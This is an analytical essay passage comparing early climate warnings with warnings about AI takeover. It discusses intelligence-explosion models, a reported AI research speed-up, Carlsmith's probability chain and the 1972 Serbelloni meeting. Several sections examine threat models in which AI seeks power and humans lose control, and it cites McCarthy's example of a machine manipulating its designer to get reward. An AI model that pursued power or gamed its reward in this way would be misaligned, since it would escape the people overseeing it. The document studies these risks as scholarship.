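More recent attempts start from economist Charles Jones's model of how research effort turns into progress. For AI, progress means an increase in software efficiency, which is how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. If doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, then r is the returns to research.

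In the model, software efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)·F^λ, where F is the research effort, λ measures how much more effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called r. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. F then grows in proportion to A, and the model becomes the equation above with p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. If r is below 1, the feedback gradually weakens.

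In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the published evidence on algorithms suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden took 0.4 to 3.6 as the plausible range for r. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that automated research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten.

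Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made their own estimates for the research group Epoch AI and then explained why they distrusted them. When they used the number of published papers as the measure of effort, their central estimates of r came out above 1 for computer vision, for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and for language models, with very wide uncertainty. They also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight in research effort. In natural logarithms, their figures give

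r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This estimate is just under the threshold, but it describes a company whose staff and compute are both growing. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed. If labour supplies only a third of the research effort, r falls to a third of its previous value, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill point out that this correction puts all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

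The data are also incomplete, because counts of papers on language miss ideas borrowed from computer vision, and figures from companies miss academic research. Jones built the model for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how much research can happen at once. In the model, a sudden flood of AI researchers would therefore produce infinite progress almost immediately. Phil Trammell examined such a limit in a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and argued that the difficulty of dividing and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could delay an explosion. Some earlier analyses also made two errors with opposite effects, and the net result is unclear. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, they underestimated how fast software was improving, which made an explosion look less likely than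 it should have, and ignored innovations that work only at large scale, which made it look more likely.

How much AI could speed up software progress depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists describe this with a parameter ρ, which is negative when each input is of limited use without the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If labour and compute have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which gives 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5 and 1,024 when it is −0.1.

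*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also addresses whether cognitive labor can substitute for compute in AI research. Attempts to answer this from AI companies' spending give opposite results, depending on whether one uses the price of a unit of compute or the price of a frontier experiment. As a commenter explains under *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, compute has become cheaper without companies shifting their budgets towards staff, which suggests that the two are substitutes. But experiments on the largest models have become more expensive, and companies have shifted their budgets towards compute, which suggests that each needs the other.

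### The speed-up at Anthropic

New evidence came in November 2026 from METR staff who had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Improvement was measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

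Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Plass, by contrast, published his inputs.

Still, the finding makes one argument against Good out of date. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. A year later, progress had measurably accelerated, and AI was probably causing most of the acceleration. People still direct the work, however, and a doubled pace does not show that the pace will keep rising.

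Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working. She reasoned that doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raised the figure to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner, which brought it close to the 12 that Anthropic staff report informally. Under Ho and Whitfill's weighting, where labour counts for only a third, labour would have to speed up by the cube instead, or 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas.

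The same finding led forecasters to different conclusions. Writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at under 4 per cent. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, once fitted to the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

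In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects automation sooner than before but is less sure about an explosion. He divides the feedback into stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The speed-up is strong evidence that better AI supplies more labour. It also rules out the view that a shortage of compute would block any gain from extra labour, but a shortage could still develop later, and Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

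The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed considerably in a short time. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. The AI-driven speed-up of November, however, was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters who revise in both directions are at least responding to data, but a model that assigned a probability of under 4 per cent to what happened three months later is a poor guide to the next few years.

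The table shows which inputs researchers can now measure.

| Quantity | State of knowledge in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute and staff at AI companies | Known fairly well from spending and headcounts |
| Growth of software efficiency | Estimated at about threefold a year, perhaps not constant |
| Recent change in the pace of progress | Measured at one company: 1.9 times, or 1.1 to 2.9 depending on method |
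| Share of the speed-up due to AI | Informed guess of about 80 per cent |
| How far AI labour can replace compute | No agreed estimate |
| p for capability in general | Not measured |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Multiplying probabilities

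*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the whole takeover argument without numbers and includes rapid self-improvement as one of its steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he drafted in 2021. He split the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. He did not include rapid self-improvement among the premises, so his conclusion can hold even if r is below 1.

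The middle column of figures is Carlsmith's. The other two columns show what happens if every premise moves a little in the same direction.

| Premise | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms them at important tasks | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it unsafe but attractive to use | 25% | 40% | 55% |
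| Some of these systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| People permanently lose power as a result | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Product | 1.0% | 5.1% | 17% |

No premise's probability differs from Carlsmith's figure by more than 15 percentage points, yet the highest product is 17 times the lowest. The errors are probably correlated, and so cancel out less than independent errors would, because someone who thinks AI is hard to make safe will tend to give high figures for several of these premises.

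Real readers differed by far more than this. Carlsmith collected estimates from reviewers of his report, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10 per cent.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky object to the method itself. They argue that any forecast looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps, because people seldom give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, and they forget to raise the later figures to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. These are fair objections to treating the product as a best estimate, but they don't provide a better one.

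The chain helps locate disagreements. If the progress of 2026 had made the first two premises certain, the product would rise only from 5 to 10 per cent. The remaining doubt is about whether people can make such systems safe and whether they can stop one that goes wrong, and measurements of how fast AI improves cannot settle either question.

### Are the probabilities any use to governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past events resemble the extinction of humanity by AI. Astronomers can deduce the risk of an asteroid impact from a theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The probabilities therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments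 to defer to it.

They also point out that nobody can check a forecaster's skill at judging very rare events. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it 1 per cent loses 0.0001 of a point, and someone who gave it 0.01 per cent loses almost nothing. One estimate is a hundred times the other, but finding out which is more accurate would take thousands of similar questions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion hardly brought the groups closer.

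Defenders of the numbers reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that a government that ignores the risk is acting as if the probability were low. This is true, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Defenders can also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some people forecast one-off political events consistently better than others. But the forecasting questions mostly resolved within a year or so, and people who forecast well over months may not do so over decades.

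The climate range also depends on judgement, because the IPCC's scientists had to decide how much weight to give to models, recent temperatures and evidence from past climates. But each of those sources limits the answer on its own, so a panel member who favoured a climate sensitivity of 0.1 °C would have to explain away all three. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report could favour a probability of 0.00002 per cent or 77 per cent without having to explain away any measurement.

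Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right about the figures. But their argument does not support treating the risk as negligible, because the unreliability of an estimate does not show that the risk is low.

### Melting ice

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a forecast needs all these steps. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they observe that anybody can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without predicting the path of each molecule. Likewise, they argue, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die, even though nobody can say how or when it would defeat humanity.

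The logical point is correct, since an outcome can be much more certain than any one path to it, and a detailed story is always less likely than its outcome. Eli Lifland makes a related point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AIs in his scenario adopt, because any single guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. But this supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if nearly all the other possible goals lead to the same outcome.

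Thermodynamics explains why the paths converge for ice. Melting a 10-gram cube takes about 3,340 joules. If the heat comes from a large amount of water at 50 °C, the ice's entropy rises by 12.2 joules per degree and the water's falls by 10.3. The total rises by 1.9, so the number of ways to arrange the molecules grows by a factor of e raised to about 10²³. The water will never turn back into a cube by chance. The prediction fails in water colder than 0 °C, where the same law implies that the cube will not melt, and a thermometer is enough to find out which case applies.

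Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about AI. Developers train a model until it performs well rather than writing its goals, so it may end up with preferences nobody chose. They argue that very few of the preferences it could have are best satisfied by a world in which people flourish. Like the argument about ice, this one relies on counting possibilities. But physicists have tested their way of counting molecular arrangements in many experiments, and nobody has a tested way of counting goals. Training also does not pick goals at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks always fail on new examples, because most of the possible networks that fit a set of training data would fail on them. In practice, trained networks often handle new examples well. The objection defeats the argument from counting alone,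 but it does not refute the claim that training can produce goals its designers did not intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that the AI would win, so they compare it to a chess program. A beginner cannot predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points above should score 99 per cent. Those ratings come from many games played from equal positions under fixed rules. Nobody has such a rating for humanity or a superintelligence, and the two would not start from equal positions, since people would at first control the power stations and data centres.

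There are reasons to expect the end state, but no law that would justify the confidence people have about ice. Whether its probability should be 10 per cent or 90 per cent depends on how training shapes goals, which researchers can study before a superintelligence exists.

### How far apart the answers are

The IPCC's range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2 to 5 °C, so the top is 2.5 times the bottom. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a ratio of 2.3. Where researchers can measure something about AI progress, their uncertainty is about as wide as the uncertainty about warming.

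The spread of estimates grows quickly with each step away from the measurements. Estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of nine, while those from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report differ by a factor of nearly four million. Views on timing also differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, while El Louadi did not consider takeover a demonstrated risk.

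Arrhenius, Callendar and Plass are a fairer comparison for the people making estimates about AI than a panel's agreed range is, because they also worked as individuals, with poor data and no panel to reconcile their results. Their estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 2 to about 6 °C, a factor of three, but they all expected the Earth to warm. The estimates of r, by contrast, include 0.4, which implies no explosion, and 3.6, which implies one.

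## The reasons AI researchers gave for waiting, and the motives behind them

By 1960 the evidence for warming was stronger than the evidence for takeover. Premise 4 of the evidential explanation is that this difference, and not social causes, led people to believe the warning about warming more than the one about takeover. Testing this requires people who wrote down why they believed or doubted a warning, and whose letters show what else was on their minds. AI researchers left such records in the early 1970s, when ten people met in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence and decided it was too soon to do anything about them.

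### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie proposed the meeting. He had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he and Good became close friends, and by 1972 he directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the events from the archives. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting and lent its villa on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972.

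Five of the ten participants worked at universities: Michie; John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford; Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London; and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Four worked for companies: Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM, and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie wanted as a lay assessor.

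Michie prepared a set of papers that included Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine and a critical essay by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He also relied on a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who did not attend. Gregory had argued that technologies often do harm in ways nobody is watching for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also thought that whether a machine should sit as a judge was a moral question, which could not be answered by counting good and bad outcomes. The group was poorly equipped to discuss this question. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that it had "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

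Green's outline of the discussion lists these risks:

- people lose freedom because machines make their decisions
- people lose control because they cannot understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities disregard human values
- machines serve as "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- democracies become tyrannical by using machines to detect, persuade and coerce people
- countries enter a cut-throat competition in machine intelligence

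The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent machines into "mixed societies". It also discussed some remedies, including having the state control access to large databases and having researchers write programs to understand other programs.

At the end, everyone signed a short conclusion. They agreed that computers and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences", but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They did not commit to any further work. Balfour told Michie that he was unsure the time was right for such an exercise.

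### The poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie had given the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would reach adult human intelligence and how serious the risk of an ultimate takeover was. According to Powell, Michie used the same questions in a wider survey, which he reported in his Nature paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973).

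The wider survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered the question about takeover, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Hardly anyone expected human-level machines in less than 20 years, and the rest split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

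AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that the article reporting the poll gives very little detail about the method and doesn't make clear who ran it. Michie did not report how many people skipped the takeover question, and a "substantial" risk with no date attached is open to many interpretations. He called the answers subjective and wished for an objective basis.

Even so, nearly half of the specialists who answered did not dismiss machine takeover. In the same years Landsberg and Lamb, two leading climatologists, doubted that carbon dioxide would cause much trouble. It is therefore far from clear that experts in 1972 believed the warning about warming more than the one about machines. The gap in expert belief that premise 4 has to explain probably appeared later. The Serbelloni group's inaction needs an explanation other than disbelief, because people who took the danger seriously chose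 to wait.

### McCarthy's reason

McCarthy gave his reason for waiting in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (file dated May 1973). He was confident that people would eventually build machines capable of any intellectual task a human can do, but he admitted that the evidence for this had hardly changed in twenty years. That evidence was the general principle that intelligence is a mechanism, and that people can understand any mechanism and put it on a computer.

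He was equally confident that people could keep such machines under control if they wanted to. He argued that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war, so AI was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. He saw little that "can or should be done about this now", because the technology for controlling AI should rest on "increased understanding of the mechanisms of intelligence".

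This is the evidential explanation in a participant's own words, and it is sensible, because engineers cannot design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows its basic form. But McCarthy offered it as a reason to postpone action, not to disbelieve the warning. He accepted that machines would outdo people but rejected the idea that people would lose control of them, and he had no better evidence for this view than Wiener had for the opposite one. His remark that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine also misses Wiener's point that an owner may want control and lose it by stating a goal badly.

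McCarthy also expected researchers to build intelligent machines by first working out how intelligence operates, so the knowledge needed for safeguards would arrive along with the machines. But it would not arrive then if people could build capable machines without understanding them. McCarthy had considered this possibility, and planned to tell the Serbelloni meeting that a system that improved itself in ways people did not understand might be dangerous. For instance, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might control the designer if that were easier than pleasing him. He considered the existing work of this kind too primitive to worry about. As Powell notes, researchers later largely abandoned McCarthy's approach for neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out the rules.

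### Powell's case against "too early"

Powell calls the researchers' claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous", and attributes it to threats to their funding and to their own politically informed speculation about the future.

The threat to funding came from the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British university science. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill about a review of AI research. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but not of the work between the two, which he labelled "building robots". Michie's laboratory did that work. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered this apparently independent report from the start, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost.

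Powell compares Michie's plans for a meeting before and after this review began. In April 1971 Michie wanted it to be on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and the subjects he named were all threats: unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and Green's outline listed about as many benefits as risks. One benefit was a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to understanding the universe. Michie had written in February 1972 that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it".

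Powell has a different explanation for McCarthy. She thinks he put off discussing remedies because he expected AI to supply them. In the speech he prepared for Serbelloni, he predicted that AI would help people foresee the consequences of rival policies far better than they could in 1972.

The dates fit Powell's account but do not prove it. In Agar's notes, Michie first responds to the report in writing in August 1972, two months after the meeting, although he may well have guessed the verdict by then. A second weakness is that Powell takes McCarthy's phrase "too early to speculate" from a history of AI by Margaret Boden. Powell corrects the same passage for saying that McCarthy refused to go to Serbelloni, when he was there. McCarthy's memorandum is a firmer guide to what he thought.

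### If the researchers had been sincere

If the researchers honestly believed that they knew too little to act, one would expect them to say so even when it did not help them. McCarthy did. Before the meeting, he told Michie that he doubted it would be useful, though he had nothing to gain by saying so. He wrote his memorandum for a meeting about government support for AI, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the American Defense Department, sponsored his project, according to the title page of *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973). Yet he wrote that progress in theory had been "disappointingly slow" and that nobody could promise high intelligence by any given date. If he had been thinking only of his grant, he would have kept this to himself.

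Lighthill's review endangered the budgets of British academics such as Michie, not those of IBM, Xerox or Mitsubishi. If fear for funding made people want to wait, Michie should have been among the keenest to wait, but he was the least keen. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, against the advice of Balfour, who had found "rather little support" for it in the group. He then tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money and participants. He invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and proposed an undergraduate course on it. AInauten's *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored* summarises a 2026 letter in which Michie's son Jonathan recalled the 1972 meeting in reply to the historian Jill Lepore, who had asked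 why nobody listened to early warnings about AI.

This comparison is evidence that the funding threat was not the main reason for the group's caution. The threat may still explain why Michie added benefits to the agenda, but that is a less serious criticism.

In other respects the group's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a sincere lack of knowledge. People who know too little to judge a future machine's harms also know too little to judge its benefits, but the group listed benefits freely, and McCarthy was sure that adequate safeguards were possible. No one said what would end the waiting. McCarthy came closest with "increased understanding", but he did not say how much would be enough or how anyone would recognise it.

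Not every danger on the list required machines as intelligent as people. Michie wrote in Nature that the backbone of automatic networks for electricity, police, banking and schools would develop anyway, from ordinary computing. He thought these networks would probably eventually also plan and make decisions, using by-products of AI research, and that city dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. One remedy he suggested was auditing computer programs. Researchers could have started by auditing the industrial control systems of the day, without a theory of intelligence, so ignorance about future machines was no reason to wait.

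Other researchers looked at the same technology and drew the opposite conclusion about when to start. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, agreed that machines were still remote from human thought, but considered it increasingly important to understand their effects. They asked experts when products would appear and whether they were desirable, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's answers in between.

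"Disingenuous" therefore seems too strong for McCarthy's view of takeover, which he held in private and stated somewhat to his own disadvantage. The word fits the group's conclusion better, because the group also applied "too early" to work that researchers could already have begun. Powell writes that further research will have to show how faith in the technology and fear of losing funding combined in each participant.

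### Science fiction and the standing of the speaker

Besides money, another possible social cause was the subject's association with science fiction. McCarthy planned to dismiss the picture of robots wanting freedom or power as a "science fiction vision", and Wiener had used the same label in 1964. McCarthy also had an argument, that programmers would have to go out of their way to give a machine human motives, but a listener might have dismissed the idea because of the label alone.

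Warming had lurid stories too. Appell's *Some Early and Important Work on Climate Science* quotes a 1956 Time article on the possibility of salt water flowing in the streets of New York and London. A 1958 television film sponsored by Bell Labs described tourists in glass-bottomed boats looking down through 150 feet of water at the drowned towers of Miami. Scientists took carbon dioxide seriously despite such pictures. The Time article ended by saying that scientists would measure the gas in the air and the sea to find out whether it was increasing, and no article about robots could have ended with a similar plan for measurement.

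Fiction may not even make people less worried about machines. Young and Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about "killer robots" and found that those who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Opposing a weapon is different from believing in a takeover, and people who already dislike robots may choose such films. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fiction made the warning less believable to the public. Fiction may have made it less believable to researchers, who had professional reputations to lose, but McCarthy's choice of words is weak evidence for that.

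If reputation had decided which warning people believed, the one about machines should have been more widely believed in 1960 than the one about warming. Wiener was among the best-known scientists in America. Meteorologists treated Callendar as an outsider, and Plass was far less famous. Among computer builders, however, Samuel may have carried more weight than Wiener.

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann spoke about both subjects in the 1950s, which allows a rough control for status. He had helped to design the first electronic computers and advised the American government on nuclear weapons, and few scientists had a higher reputation. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a magazine article of June 1955 that Appell quotes, he wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have changed the air enough to explain "a general warming of the world by about one degree Fahrenheit".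 His friend Stanisław Ulam reported the other remark in a tribute published in 1958, a year after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

Neither von Neumann's remark about warming nor the remark about a singularity convinced the experts. Meteorologists went on doubting carbon dioxide after 1955 despite von Neumann's reputation. But he had named a cause, an effect and a size, so other people could check his claim, whereas the remark about a singularity contained nothing to check, whoever made it. His claim turned out to be partly wrong, since most of the warming before 1940 was natural.

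This comparison is only a partial control. Von Neumann made the second remark in private, so readers in 1955 had no chance to believe or reject it. The remark concerned technology in general and, as Ulam reports it, did not mention machines taking control. In the article, von Neumann used carbon dioxide to show that people could already alter the climate, not to warn about the gas itself. He was more worried that governments would alter the climate on purpose.

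The physicist Edward Teller, known for his part in developing the hydrogen bomb, gave a much plainer warning. In 1959 he told a conference celebrating the centenary of the American oil industry that a 10 per cent rise in carbon dioxide would be enough to melt the ice caps and submerge New York, which was a great exaggeration. He added that the matter was "more serious than most people tend to believe". His audience did underestimate it, and so did leading climatologists a decade later, whom Teller had not persuaded despite his fame.

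### Does explaining a mechanism raise belief?

Historical cases cannot show what people would have believed if someone had explained the evidence differently. Experiments can, though only for people living now.

Ranney and Clark (2016) report seven studies of Americans' beliefs about global warming in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*. They first questioned 270 people in San Diego, none of whom could explain the mechanism of global warming. In later experiments, participants, many of them students, received 2 to 45 minutes of instruction. One version was a text of about 400 words on how greenhouse gases let sunlight in but absorb the Earth's infrared light. Participants then understood the mechanism better and accepted global warming more firmly. The change lasted beyond the session and occurred among conservatives as well as liberals.

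The experiment seems to support the evidential explanation, since people who learned the mechanism became more willing to believe the warning. It shows that an understandable mechanism helps, but not whether a calculable one helps more, because the text explained the cause of warming in words and did not calculate how much the Earth would warm. Wiener also gave a causal explanation in words when he described a machine too fast to correct.

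In two of the other experiments, seven striking statistics raised acceptance without any explanation of the mechanism, and a set of misleading statistics lowered it. The participants responded to information whether or not it was good evidence, so the fact that people change their minds when they hear facts does not show that their beliefs depend on how good the evidence is.

The effects were modest shifts on rating scales, and most of the follow-up studies have come from Ranney and his collaborators. The evidence would be stronger if other groups had repeated this work as often as they have repeated that of the American legal scholar Dan Kahan.

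Kahan argues that on disputed subjects people tend to believe what their group believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults about the risk of climate change and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. People who knew more science were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), whereas they should have been more worried if ignorance caused the doubt. Concern rose a little with knowledge among people with egalitarian and communal values but fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, so the two groups disagreed most among their best-informed members.

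Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed 1,500 Americans an invented scientist with excellent credentials and asked whether he was a trustworthy expert. Some read that he considered climate change an established danger, and others that he thought the evidence unsettled, but his degrees and university were the same in both versions. When he described the danger as established, people with individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to call him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. A speaker's status therefore depends partly on whether listeners already agree with him, which makes it hard to treat status as a separate cause of belief.

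Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) later confirmed some of this using a large national survey. They found that political disagreement about climate change was wider among Americans with more education and scientific knowledge, but they found little such disagreement about nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

Kahan's stronger claim, that people use their skill with numbers to defend their political side, has held up less well. He based this on an experiment in which 1,111 Americans saw the same invented figures, presented either as a test of a skin cream or as a test of gun control. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately, but on gun control they did so mainly when the right answer suited their politics. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) and a large American study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) did not confirm that skill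 with numbers makes this bias worse.

Kahan's findings and Ranney and Clark's conflict less than they seem to. Kahan's survey compared people who already differed in general knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Ranney and Clark taught people one fact that almost none of them knew and measured how their opinions changed. A person's group can determine their initial opinion, and an explanation can still change it a little.

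Neither line of research explains much about the experts of the 1950s to 1970s, who were not members of the public reading a 400-word text. Nor was either warning associated with a political party in those years. Group loyalty may help explain why many Americans rejected global warming after 1990, when politicians had taken sides, but it cannot explain why climatologists in 1970 were doubtful or why half of Michie's computer scientists called the risk of takeover negligible.

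### How money and institutions produce evidence

Money and institutions also determine which evidence exists, so the two explanations treated so far as rivals are connected. Von Neumann's reputation, for example, helped him obtain computers and staff for calculating the weather, though it did not persuade meteorologists that carbon dioxide was warming the Earth. In 1955, at his urging, the United States Weather Bureau set up a small group under Joseph Smagorinsky to simulate the circulation of the whole atmosphere. Syukuro Manabe joined the group and later, with Richard Wetherald, ran the 1967 simulation of doubled carbon dioxide, which gave a warming of 2.3 °C. Von Neumann's standing, a social cause, thus led to one of the calculations that later convinced other scientists. Military spending on spectroscopy had likewise led to Plass's calculations.

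Lighthill's report shows the process running the other way. Its criticisms rested partly on evidence. Lighthill complained that programs for proving theorems had disappointed because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast, the problem Samuel had met in checkers. The Science Research Council printed the report with comments from other specialists, including Michie's objections (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Social influences also shaped the report. The council had steered the inquiry, and Agar traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill had held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Whatever the mixture of evidence and social influence, the result was less money for the kind of research that McCarthy thought safeguards would have to wait for.

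The rule for classifying mixed cases, which asks what changed people's minds, works only when somebody has made a measurement. Engineers in 1960 could have tested how fast a machine must run before its operator can no longer correct it, and researchers in 1973 could have tried auditing the industrial control systems that already existed. The lack of results from such tests was a fair reason to doubt the warning about machines. But the tests were missing partly because few people with money or influence wanted them, so a historian who attributes all the doubt to the state of the evidence overstates how much the evidence explains.

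More funding could not have made the two warnings equal. ARPA spent heavily on AI, yet after the first ten years of work at Stanford, McCarthy still could not say how an intelligent machine would work. The carbon dioxide that Keeling measured was already in the air, and a modest grant was enough to find out whether it was increasing. Michie's £4,000 might have paid for a useful study of how well operators understood industrial control systems, but no sum could have paid to measure the goals of a machine that nobody had designed.

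## Other warnings that separate a known mechanism from an existing cause

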